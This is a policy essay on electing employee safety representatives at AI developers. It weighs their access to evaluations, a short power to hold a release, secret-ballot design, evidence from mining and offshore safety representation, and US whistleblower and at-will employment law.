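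A representative could do a lot with the same kinds of evidence. The job would require the right to read internal reports and question the people who wrote them, but perhaps not to download a model or run dangerous tests. That should make the role easier for a security team to accept.

A representative would need to do more than talk to colleagues. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but a representative who took the first as a measure of the company's overall progress would badly mislead the board.

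Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. This is the company's main argument for secrecy, and it is a good reason not to publish the information but a weaker reason to withhold it from eight employee representatives who already owe the company a duty of confidentiality.

Anthropic now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, which might seem to make an elected representative unnecessary. The company also argues that evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially, and an elected employee would meet neither condition. METR's staff are more independent and far more expert than most representatives would be.

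But outside evaluators work on terms the company has agreed to. In the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what Anthropic had removed. The October reviewers needed Anthropic's permission to publish anything, although it removed nothing. An outsider may also not know which records to request. The evaluator in the example knows that a test log exists and which entries look strange, and a representative could pass this on to METR. The rules would have to permit such conversations explicitly, since the three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say it punished them partly for working with outside researchers.

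### Should a representative be able to delay a release?

French works committees could only advise on most matters, but consulting them took time. According to Lattes, rules introduced in 2013 normally allowed a committee one month to give its opinion, or two if it brought in an expert. Courts can enforce the wait, so French representatives can delay some decisions they have no power to block. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had begun using them before its committee had finished considering them.

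The case for a similar power at AI developers is that a written answer is of little use if it arrives after the model has been released. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that the public has downloaded.

Managers have reasonable objections to letting representatives delay a release. A rival might release first, the representatives might be wrong, or they might threaten a delay to win an argument about something else, such as pay. The power to delay would also give the company a stronger motive to suspend or dismiss them.

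The value of a right to be heard depends on what the company has promised. If a developer has committed to stop when it cannot show that a model is safe, a representative can ask whether it has shown this. Without such a commitment, the representative can only call the release unwise, and management can disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop in such cases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that rigid rules become outdated in this field, but a representative has less to enforce when the rules are flexible.

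A short hold seems the best compromise. Five of the eight representatives could postpone a release for up to three working days, once per model, while management wrote its answer and the directors read it. In the example, the release would move from Thursday to the following Tuesday. That would give somebody above the evaluator's manager time to learn that the 50 tests were missing, but it would not be enough time to run them, so the company would still have to choose to do so. Requiring five votes would stop one representative from delaying a release over a grudge. It would also let a cautious majority silence the only member who understood the problem, so a single representative should still be able to write to the board.

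A veto would be much harder to justify. The eight representatives would have no better claim than the directors to decide what risks the public should bear. If anyone has the power to forbid a release outright, it should be a public authority.

A hold on public releases alone would also come too late for some dangers. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and in August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell. If such a model can break into computer networks, the danger begins when staff start using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the review the company carries out before deploying a model internally. A representative could sit in on that review, and the three-day hold could apply there too.

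## What does a secret ballot add?

A secret ballot would hide which employees voted for a critical candidate. It would also give the winner a mandate that a lone objector lacks. A show of hands can produce a mandate too, but a weaker one, because people may have voted to please their manager or their friends.

If the evaluator with doubts about Thursday's release goes to management on their own, the manager can treat those doubts as one person's opinion. A security engineer elected with 240 of 375 votes can raise the same doubts without having to show that anyone else cares. The votes make it harder to dismiss the engineer as a crank, but they aren't evidence that the doubts are sound, since most of the voters know nothing about the tests.

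### The letter that nearly everyone signed

Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly stating a view one does not hold. An employee does this by praising a testing plan in a meeting while privately thinking it is poor. When many people do this, each doubter may believe they are the only one.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, staff signed a public letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned. Within three days of the dismissal, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman soon returned. The employees had signed by name, and Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, lists among them Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to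 remove Altman, and Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced him.

Some of the signatories had serious doubts about Altman, as they testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he later signed the letter to try to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati said Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (trial report on SarkariForms).

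Sutskever and Campbell may have been expressing their real preferences when they signed the letter. Someone who distrusts a chief executive can still prefer his return to the collapse of the company, and would vote the same way in secret. The letter combined several questions, so a signature could not show which one the signer was answering.

There is also some evidence of pressure. Wccftech, relaying Business Insider's interviews with current and former employees soon afterwards, reports that some had felt pressure to sign and that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. Tasha McCauley, then a director, testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

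Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the following April, was one of the few who did not sign the letter. He says that before his dismissal a company lawyer asked him what he had been doing during the board crisis and whether he was loyal (Transformer, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a large share of those who refused to sign had left within six months, and suspects that many others signed to protect themselves. The departures are weak evidence that people signed for that reason, because they came after the letter and people who disagreed with the company's direction had their own reasons to leave.

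Staff also had money at stake. Investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) described the sale as "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. A venture capital firm had also reportedly helped to draft the letter (Fortune, 2023). A secret ballot would have removed the fear of being seen not to sign, but employees would have had just as much to gain from the share sale.

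The letter therefore cannot show how many employees privately wanted Altman back, though the number was probably large. Supporters would have been a minority of the 770 employees only if at least 363 of the 747 signatories, nearly half, had signed against their own view. But the board could not tell from the 97% who signed whether true support was 95% or 60%.

### Secret votes and signed cards

Union certification in Canada provides a better test of how people behave when others can see their choice. A union there needs certification, the legal right to bargain for a workplace. Under card check, it can get this by collecting signed membership cards from enough workers, typically 50% to 55%. Under compulsory voting, the union still collects cards but must then win a secret ballot. Provinces have switched between the two systems at different times, so researchers can compare them.

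Johnson (2001), in *Card Check or Mandatory Representation Vote?*, used data from nine provinces from 1978 to 1996. On average, 69% of certification applications succeeded. Compulsory votes lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points, after she allowed for unemployment, the mix of industries, lasting differences between provinces and gradual trends within them. The true effect could be larger, because card check may encourage unions to try workplaces where they are less likely to win.

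Riddell (2004), in *Union Certification Success under Voting versus Card-Check Procedures*, studied more than 6,500 private-sector cases in British Columbia, which introduced compulsory votes in 1984 and dropped them in 1993. The certification success rate fell by an average of 19 points during the voting years and rose by about as much afterwards. A long decline in support for unions could explain the fall but not the recovery. Johnson's data also include British Columbia's voting years, so the two studies are not fully independent, and the province may have been an unusual case.

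Both sides of the political argument cite these results. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours secret ballots, reads Riddell's 19-point difference as a sign that cards overstate support. CEPR, an American think tank that favours card check, cites Johnson's work to show how much compulsory votes hurt unions.

Either could be right, because a worker who signed a card may vote no for different reasons. One worker signs because a friend is standing at the desk, then votes no in private. Another wants the union but votes no after managers hint during the campaign that the site might close. A secret ballot protects the first worker from pressure by colleagues. It also hides the second worker's vote from the employer, but the campaign gives the employer time to frighten people before they vote. Riddell found that management opposition was twice as effective under elections as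 under card check, so employer pressure probably explains part of the drop, though part could also come from workers who never wanted the union.

After British Columbia brought back card check in 2022, applications rose so much that the province's labour board built up a backlog, according to the Labour Relations Code Review Panel (2025). Most of the panel, with one member dissenting, wanted to keep the system but proposed that the cards state clearly that signing counts as a vote for the union, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Unions can also do well in secret ballots. The National Law Review's *Three Takeaways from the NLRB’s FY 2025 Petition Statistics* (2026) reports that unions in the United States won 81.9% of recognition elections in the 2025 fiscal year. However, a union that expects to lose can choose not to ask for an election.

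Staff electing a safety representative would be filling a post that already exists, so management could not abolish the post by winning the vote, but it could still back a candidate who would cause no trouble. The Canadian evidence is a reason to keep the vote secret and the campaign short. Johnson notes that the Canadian laws of the time required a vote within 5 to 7 working days of an application, while American workers usually waited two or three months. An AI developer's staff might need two weeks, since people in one office may never have met a candidate from another. Candidates should also be able to nominate themselves, because if each needed ten colleagues' signatures, those ten would lose the secrecy the ballot was meant to give them.

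### When only six people vote

Suppose a safety team of six elects its own representative, and one candidate gets all six votes. The team's manager then knows how every member voted, even if the company kept the ballot papers secret. If the result is five to one, the dissenter knows how all the others voted, and a manager who guesses that a particular member voted for the winner has a five in six chance of being right.

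*Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) gives a formula for the risk that election results reveal how people voted. If N people vote, and each independently chooses candidate h with probability w<sub>h</sub>, the expected number of votes revealed is N × Σ w<sub>h</sub><sup>N</sup>. If six voters each have a 70% chance of choosing one candidate and a 30% chance of choosing the other, this is 6 × (0.7<sup>6</sup> + 0.3<sup>6</sup>), or about 0.71. There is a 12% chance of a unanimous result, which would reveal all six votes. The table shows how quickly that chance falls as the electorate grows.

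| Voters | Chance of a unanimous result if each voter is 70% likely to choose the favourite | If each is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 53% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.003% |

The risk in a small team is probably higher than the formula gives, because it treats votes as independent and people who work together tend to agree.

The simplest remedy is a larger constituency. In the company with 3,000 staff and eight representatives, an average constituency of 375 would make an accidental unanimous result almost impossible, provided the company published only one total for each constituency. Kuriwaki and colleagues found that in the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where about 2.1 million people voted, reporting results only by precinct could have exposed at least one choice made by each of 19 voters. Reporting each precinct's postal, in-person and other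 votes separately raised that number to 1,088. An AI developer that broke its results down by team, or listed remote voters separately, would create the same problem.

An outside body should run the count, so that the company's administrators cannot trace online votes. Paper ballots avoid this problem if enough people vote at the same place. In small constituencies, the outside body could announce only the winners' names. Staff would then have to trust a count they could not see, so each candidate should be able to send an observer or ask for a recount.

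### Whom the staff might elect

A secret ballot conceals how each employee voted, but everyone still knows who won and who stood as a critic and lost. The proposal therefore also requires approval before a representative can be dismissed, a protection that in France extends to candidates.

A harder problem is that voters with a stake in the company may not want a critic. Joshua Achiam, the former head of OpenAI's mission alignment team, confirmed at the Musk trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). If a delayed release cut the company's value by 1%, someone with a $10 million stake would lose $100,000. A secret ballot may make this problem worse, because an employee who would be embarrassed to vote openly for a complacent candidate can do so in private.

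There seems to be no study of how share ownership affects such votes. Employees who own shares may still choose well, since a disaster could cost them far more than a short delay, and many of them joined the company because they cared about safety. The rules could also limit the effect of a complacent representative by letting staff take a concern to any of the eight representatives and requiring whoever receives it to pass it on in writing. If a single representative can write to the board, staff need to elect only one who is willing to do so.

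Even that may be too much to expect in a company-wide vote. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 employees work on testing, safety and security. If everyone has eight votes and the eight most popular candidates win, the other 2,850 can fill every seat. Proportional voting would help, but a group would still need just over a ninth of the votes to be sure of a seat. That is 334 people if everyone votes, so the safety staff would need 184 more votes from other employees.

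Reserved seats would be more reliable. The 150 safety employees could elect two of the eight representatives themselves, in a separate constituency large enough to keep their votes secret. In France, manual and clerical workers already normally vote separately from engineers and managers. The other six representatives would each have 475 constituents, so a safety employee's vote would count for about six times as much as anyone else's. That imbalance would be hard to defend if the representatives ran the company, but it is easier to accept for representatives who mostly ask questions, especially as the two would still need three others to delay a release.

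The company might try to manipulate the constituency's boundary. Campbell testified that in 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which worked on preparing for highly capable AI, and that about half its members left instead of taking other jobs there. If a reserved seat belonged to a named team, management could abolish the seat by reorganising. The rules should define the constituency by the work people do, have the outside body that runs the election draw up the list of voters, and let representatives serve out their terms even if the company dissolves their teams.

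## Have elected safety representatives made dangerous workplaces safer?

Worker representation has probably made some dangerous workplaces safer, but there is little evidence that elections were the reason. The clearest result comes from American coal mines, where unionized miners had fewer serious accidents and deaths. Studies of British factories and Finnish companies found small or uncertain effects. All of this research concerns harm to workers, whereas the AI harms people fear most are rare and may affect people outside the company.

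### What British law gave offshore workers

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Fourteen months later, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* came into force and gave the workforce of every normally staffed installation in British waters the right to elect safety representatives. These regulations are the closest precedent for the proposed office at AI developers because the representatives deal only with safety, unions have no formal part in choosing them, and a rare failure can kill almost everyone on site.

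The installation manager divides the workforce into at least two constituencies of 3 to 40 people, grouped by area, type of work, employer or another objective criterion. Both contractors and permanent employees can vote and stand. Each constituency elects one representative, normally for two years. A candidate needs a nominator and a seconder from the same constituency. If more than one person stands, the manager runs a secret ballot, and a worker who thinks it was unfair can ask the government to annul it and order another.

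A constituency of three is too small to keep votes secret, and so is a safety team of six. With 40 voters, votes are much less likely to be exposed, and people still have a fair chance of knowing the candidates. With constituencies of 40, the AI developer with 3,000 staff in the earlier example would have 75 representatives instead of eight.

Offshore representatives can investigate hazards and complaints, and can inspect any part of the installation every three months if they give written notice. The employer must allow as much paid time as the job needs, without a monthly limit like the one in France, and must pay for training. A safety committee chaired by the manager meets at least once every three months, and the owner must keep the record of each meeting at an onshore address for at least six years.

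If two representatives believe there is an imminent risk of serious injury, they can require the manager to send a written report to a government inspector, and they can write to the inspector themselves, but they cannot stop the work. A similar rule would suit an AI developer. Two of the eight representatives could require the company to explain a disputed release to a regulator in writing, even without the five votes needed to delay it.

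Representatives also gained access to the safety case, a document in which the operator sets out an installation's main hazards and how it controls them. Under a 1992 amendment they could read all of it, copy the parts they needed and expect the owner to consult them while preparing it. But an employer may withhold information if disclosure would seriously damage its business for reasons unrelated to health and safety. AI developers would probably use such an exception to protect details of an unreleased model. The regulations also cover only the workforce's own health and safety, which would not include a risk of polluting the coast unless it endangered people on board.

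The 1989 regulations did not protect representatives from dismissal. A representative lost office when their employment ended or after twelve weeks away from the installation, so an employer could remove a critic by dismissing them or posting them elsewhere for that long. Parliament added protection in March 1992 with the *Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act 1992*, which treated dismissal for acting as a safety representative like dismissal for union activity. The Act also covered penalties short of dismissal, which the French prior-approval requirement largely does not cover. But it protected only employees, although self-employed contractors could also be elected.

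Britain did not require employers to get approval before dismissing a safety representative. When an MP asked about the new Act in June 1992, the employment minister Michael Forsyth replied that people who believed their rights had been infringed could complain to an industrial tribunal (Hansard, 1992). A dismissed representative would already be out of office by then. Parliament repealed the Act in August 1993, the same year a wider law gave all employees protection on health and safety grounds (Brightmine, *Victimisation on health and safety grounds*).

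It is hard to tell how much safer the representatives have made offshore work. The regulations took effect on every normally staffed installation on the same day, so there were no similar platforms without representatives to compare. Safety cases were introduced soon afterwards, so a later fall in accidents could be due to either reform. Legal texts also don't show how often representatives use their powers or how many keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, though Parliament evidently thought reprisals were a real enough danger to legislate against them.

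### Did injuries fall where workers had representatives?

British factories allow a better comparison, because some had safety committees and others did not. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) used data on 432 private manufacturing sites from a 1990 national survey. They estimated that sites where managers alone handled safety had 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees. Where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee, the estimated rate was 5.7 lower, a difference of more than half. British safety regulators cited the result in policy papers, and the Trades Union Congress, the country's union federation, still uses it in *The Union Effect*.

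In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) tried to reproduce the result using the same survey and could not. The table gives both sets of estimates for sites with a committee devoted to safety.

| Who chose the committee's employee members | Injuries per 1,000 employees: Reilly and colleagues | Injuries per 1,000 employees: Nichols and colleagues |
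|---|---|---|
| No committee or other consultation | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Unions chose all of them | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Unions chose some of them | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Unions chose none of them | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In the second set, none of the differences from the first row is statistically significant. The original analysis used 42 variables for 432 sites, and one industry category contained only four sites, so small differences in how the researchers classified the sites could change the results.

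Nichols and colleagues then merged all forms of representation into one group and found 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees with representation and 3.4 without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in a 1998 survey was also small and could easily have been due to chance.

At the time of the 1990 survey, only unionised workplaces had the right to demand a safety committee. Dangerous workplaces may be more likely to unionise, which would make committees look less effective than they are. When Nichols and colleagues corrected for this in the 1998 data, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with representation and 36 without. The correction relied partly on average pay, which may itself be related to how dangerous a job is, so this larger difference is also uncertain. Nichols and colleagues concluded only that safety should not be left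 to management alone.

Neither analysis can isolate the effect of election, because the survey included a question about whether unions had chosen the committee members but none about whether colleagues had elected them. Union backing may not have been decisive either, since even in the original estimates, committees with no union-chosen members did almost as well as committees whose members were all chosen by unions.

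The evidence from American coal mines is stronger. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) examined 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 355 were unionised for at least part of that time. She controlled for factors including each mine's size, age, location and past injuries. She also sorted injuries by how easily they could go unreported, since a bad back that developed over years is much more likely to go unreported than a death.

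Compared with similar non-union mines, union mines had about 65% fewer deaths and 24% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, but they reported 35% more injuries of other kinds. The most likely explanation is that union miners had fewer serious accidents but reported more of their minor injuries, perhaps because they were less afraid of reprisals. Some unions may also have encouraged exaggerated claims. Only 353 miners died in the 18 years, so the estimate for deaths is imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from 29% to 83%.

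Union mines may have been safer for reasons that Morantz could not measure, such as a more experienced workforce. To test this, we can compare the same mines with and without a union, using the 164 that gained or lost one during the period. Deaths were still much lower while these mines had a union, but traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, which could be chance. The test is not decisive, because more than half of these mines also went through a major upheaval, such as a new operator or a collapse in output, at about the time they gained or lost their union.

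If the effect is real, it is due more to the union than to any election. The miners' union had safety staff in Washington, regional officials who dealt with federal inspectors, and a committee at each mine. Its agreement with a large employers' association let these committees shut down dangerous sections. Inspectors also spent more time at union mines, which might explain part of the difference. Morantz doubts that it explains much, because the extra inspection was greatest at small mines, while serious accidents fell most at large ones. The fall in traumatic injuries became clear only around 2000. She thinks the most promising explanation for the delay is that the union needed years to train its safety committees.

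Finland offers a cleaner test of representation alone, without a strong union role or new inspections. From 1991, employees in firms with at least 150 workers had a right to be represented in management, usually through an advisory council. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms somewhat above this size with smaller ones, before and after the law. Long sickness absence, which includes absence after accidents, hardly changed. In the larger firms, about 7.5% of workers over 40 had taken more than ten working days of sick leave in a year. The estimated effect of the law was a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

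This result does not rule out a useful effect. Some firms crossed the 150-worker line after Harju and colleagues sorted them into groups, which dilutes the comparison. Once the researchers corrected for this, their margin of error allowed for a fall of up to about 2.4 points, almost a third of the original level. Ordinary illnesses could also mask a drop in accidents.

In 2008 Finland extended shop-floor representation from firms with at least 30 employees to those with at least 20. Harju and colleagues again found small effects. The clearest was that workers thought better of their relations with management. These were general representatives with few powers, so the finding is mainly a reason to doubt that weak offices achieve much. Representation did not cost firms much, however. After the 1991 law, productivity rose by about 7% in the larger firms and profit margins did not fall.

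### Delegates whom the mines could ignore

French miners began electing safety delegates in the 1890s. *Seguridad minera y consolidación del movimiento obrero en el noroeste de Francia* (Muñiz Sánchez, 2015) describes the delegates' work between the world wars at the Société des Mines de Lens, the dominant coal company in the Pas-de-Calais. Before there were delegates, two state engineers and two assistants oversaw 23 mining concessions with 25,000 workers, so the delegates at least greatly increased the number of people monitoring safety.

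At first the companies put up their own candidates and pressured voters. Unions gained control of the elections after new rules introduced voting booths, banned handing out sealed envelopes and limited the company to two agents at the polling station. Delegates could also take up grievances without fear of dismissal. Some were also paid for sitting on the miners' relief fund, and with both incomes they could stop working in the mine altogether.

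Despite this independence, the authorities ignored most of what the delegates reported. A communist delegate seeking votes in 1932 described the work as "eternal reports, eternal observations". A delegate made only two visits a month and could not give miners instructions or even speak to them. A company employee had to come along, and the delegate waited at the pithead until one appeared, which gave managers time to hide problems. Only the state's mining engineers could order changes, and many of them had worked for a mining company or hoped to. Many delegates served a whole three-year term without managing to see the engineer. The companies rarely filled in the space for their reply on the delegates' reports.

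The delegates' reports on accidents were more useful, because they helped injured miners claim disability pensions. But accidents increased in these years as the company mechanised and pushed miners to produce more. They might have increased faster without the delegates, but the delegates had no power to slow the work down.

Elections also drew delegates into disputes beyond safety. The unions valued delegates largely as organisers whose time the companies paid for. In their campaign leaflets, socialists and communists gave more space to attacking each other than to safety.

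The miners at Lens therefore had elected delegates with a good deal of job security, but whether a report led to action depended on the inspectors.

### What carries over to AI developers

The injury figures cannot be applied to AI developers. Morantz could compare union and non-union mines because the mines in her study had more than 29,000 traumatic injuries. Suppose that five of ten AI developers have safety representatives, that each developer without them has a 2% chance per year of causing a serious incident, and that representatives halve that chance. Over ten years, one would expect one incident among the five developers without representatives and half an incident among the five with them, too few to show whether representatives reduced the risk.

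A standard formula gives the number of company-years needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yearly risks p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

With risks of 2% and 1%, n is about 2,300. Five companies would need more than 450 years to accumulate that much experience, and that assumes someone notices each incident and traces it to the right developer. If criminals use a model to break into a bank, the bank may never find out which model they used, let alone which tests its developer had skipped.

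Mines and oil rigs also have rare disasters, such as the Piper Alpha explosion, and injury counts are a poor guide to the chance of one. In 1906, sixteen years after France created the miners' delegates, a disaster at Courrières, in the same coalfield as Lens, killed 1,099 miners. The studies of ordinary injuries therefore leave some doubt about whether safety representatives prevent catastrophes, even in the industries studied.

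A more important difference is that miners work under the roof they are worried about, so they have a strong personal reason to report a crack and to elect someone who will insist on a repair. They also find out fairly soon whether their representative's warnings were sensible. But if a representative at an AI developer persuades management to run 50 missing tests and the model then causes no harm, colleagues cannot tell whether the tests were worth the delay. At the next election, they will struggle to tell a careful representative from an alarmist.

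Morantz's finding about reporting seems more likely to carry over to AI developers. If workers report more small problems when they have support, a safety representative could help create an early record of skipped tests, strange results and failed safeguards, which developers might otherwise lack. A sharp rise in recorded concerns after the first election would then be an encouraging sign. Researchers could also measure how quickly management answered concerns and how often it changed its plans. These measures would be imperfect, because a representative might file trivial complaints and a company might make trivial changes. The comparison with mining is also uncertain, because Morantz inferred the difference in reporting from the pattern of injuries and the miners had a powerful union.

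The experience at Lens applies well to AI developers, because the outcome there depended on who could order a change, not on the type of danger. A representative at an AI developer could win a secret ballot, be fully protected from dismissal and still spend years writing reports that nobody acts on. Preventing this would require a regulator with a duty to reply and enough staff who understood the reports. The regulator would also have the same problem as the French mining engineers, since many of its experts might hope for much better-paid jobs at the companies they oversee.

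The coal miners' union may have needed decades to get its safety committees to reduce serious accidents. AI developers release new models every few months, and most of their staff have no union to train them. Safety representatives there would need outside experts from their first day.

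## What does at-will employment change?

Under at-will employment, an American employer can normally dismiss a representative without prior approval, and has to defend its reasons only if the representative sues. A French employer must first get an inspector's approval. Requiring prior approval in the United States would therefore take a new law or an unusual contract, and federal labour law is an obstacle to some versions of both.

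### The rule, its exceptions and Montana

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the Labor Code makes jobs of no fixed length at-will. A manager there may dismiss an evaluator over their assessment of a model, even if the assessment is correct, unless another rule forbids that reason.

Many statutes forbid dismissal for particular reasons, such as race, age or union activity. State courts have added other exceptions, and the most useful one for safety staff covers dismissals that violate public policy. Richard Green inspected parts at Ralee Engineering, a Californian supplier to aircraft makers, and told managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The company dismissed him in 1991, citing a fall in orders. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let him sue, because firing him for his complaints would undermine the public policy expressed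 in federal aviation regulations.

The same court requires the policy to come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation. Aircraft makers were subject to detailed federal rules on the quality of parts, but AI developers had almost nothing comparable before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. An evaluator dismissed in 2024 for complaining about skipped tests would have had trouble identifying such a policy.

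Some courts also enforce promises in a staff handbook, but usually not if the employee has signed a statement that the job is at will, and AI developers' contracts tend to contain one. A few states forbid dismissals in bad faith, typically those made to avoid paying a commission the employee had almost earned. That rule might help someone dismissed just before a vesting date.

Montana is the only state to have dropped the at-will rule for most employees. Under a 1987 law, an employer there needs good cause, but not anyone's prior permission, to dismiss an employee who has completed a probationary period. The period is twelve months unless the employer sets another, and an employer can extend it to eighteen. Good cause includes any "legitimate business reason". An employee dismissed without good cause can recover up to four years' lost wages and benefits, minus whatever they earned or could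 have earned elsewhere, but can't get the old job back. A researcher who found an equally well-paid job within a month would recover very little.

### One dismissal in two systems

Suppose the security engineer from the earlier example, an elected representative, writes to management on Monday 1 March 2027 about the missing hacking tests, which the company had promised in its published safety policy. On Tuesday the company decides to dismiss the engineer for copying a confidential test log. The table shows how the case would proceed under the French procedure and under current Californian law. The Californian dates after 2 March are guesses because they depend on lawyers and courts.

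| Date | French procedure | Californian law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The company invites the engineer to an interview | The company dismisses the engineer and cuts off pay and access to the log |
| 10 March | The interview takes place | The engineer is looking for a lawyer |
| 15 March | The committee hears the engineer and votes | The lawyer is gathering evidence |
| 17 March | The company applies to the inspector | The engineer sues and asks a judge for a temporary order |
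| Early April | The inspector hears both sides | The judge rules on the temporary order |
| 17 May | The inspector's two months end, and silence means refusal | The two sides are exchanging documents |
| 2028 or later | A court may still be hearing an appeal | The case goes to trial |

In France, the company has to prove the misconduct, and the inspector has to look for a link between the dismissal and the engineer's elected role, even if the engineer cannot show one. In California, the engineer must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, according to the text of the law in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

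That second step is hard on companies. If a jury thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the engineer over the log alone, the company loses, because clear and convincing evidence means a high probability. But if the jury thinks it 40% likely that the note about the tests played any part, the engineer loses at the first step and the company has to prove nothing. An engineer without access to the company's messages may well be stuck at the first step for months.

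The temporary order is the best part of the Californian law. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the judge acted by early April, the engineer could be back at work before a French inspector would have ruled. A French employer that alleged serious misconduct could have kept its representative suspended until that ruling.

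So the Californian procedure is not always slower. The bigger difference is that a French employer cannot lawfully dismiss its representative without applying to the inspector, whereas an American dismissal stands unless the employee finds a lawyer and contests it. Many people would take a new job instead, especially if their field has few employers and they hope to work for another of them.

American law already requires prior approval for some dismissals. A federal agency can remove an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the agency, only after a separate board has held a hearing and found good cause. The Justice Department said in 2025 that it would no longer defend the main protections for these judges, because it thinks they unconstitutionally limit the president's control of the executive branch. That objection would not apply to a private company's staff.

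### The whistleblower laws that cover AI staff

The table lists the main laws and proposals as of December 2026. The last column shows what prior approval would add to each.

| Law | Status | What it protects | Remedy | What prior approval would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Reports of catastrophic risk by some employees, and of legal violations by all | Lawsuit, temporary order, legal fees | Cover for doubts that meet neither test |
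| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Nothing specific to AI staff | That of the state's general whistleblower law | A decision before the job ends |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | A bill | Reports of substantial and specific dangers, and of violations | Reinstatement and double back pay | Pay and access during the inquiry |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | In force for listed companies | Reports of fraud on investors | Reinstatement and back pay | Cover for dangers that mislead no investor |

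SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including of SB 53 itself. If a catastrophic risk breaks no law, it protects only "covered employees" who report it, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a small part of the safety team. Neither protection covers contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed.

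The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow too. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), a single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The evaluator in the earlier example worries that criminals could use a model to break into computer networks. Under the Institute for Law & AI's reading of the law, such an attack would fall outside the definition, however great the damage, because a human would be directing it.

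A better option for the evaluator is to rely on the requirement that large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If a developer skips tests it promised in its framework, that may be a violation, which any employee can report. If it promised only to test its models "as appropriate", there may be no violation to report, so vaguer promises leave staff less protected.

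Telling a safety representative might not count as a protected report. The law covers disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities, to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A security engineer with a representative's right to question people and read test logs could plausibly fit the last description, but a representative from the sales team probably could not. A legislature creating the office should state that every representative can both make and receive protected reports.

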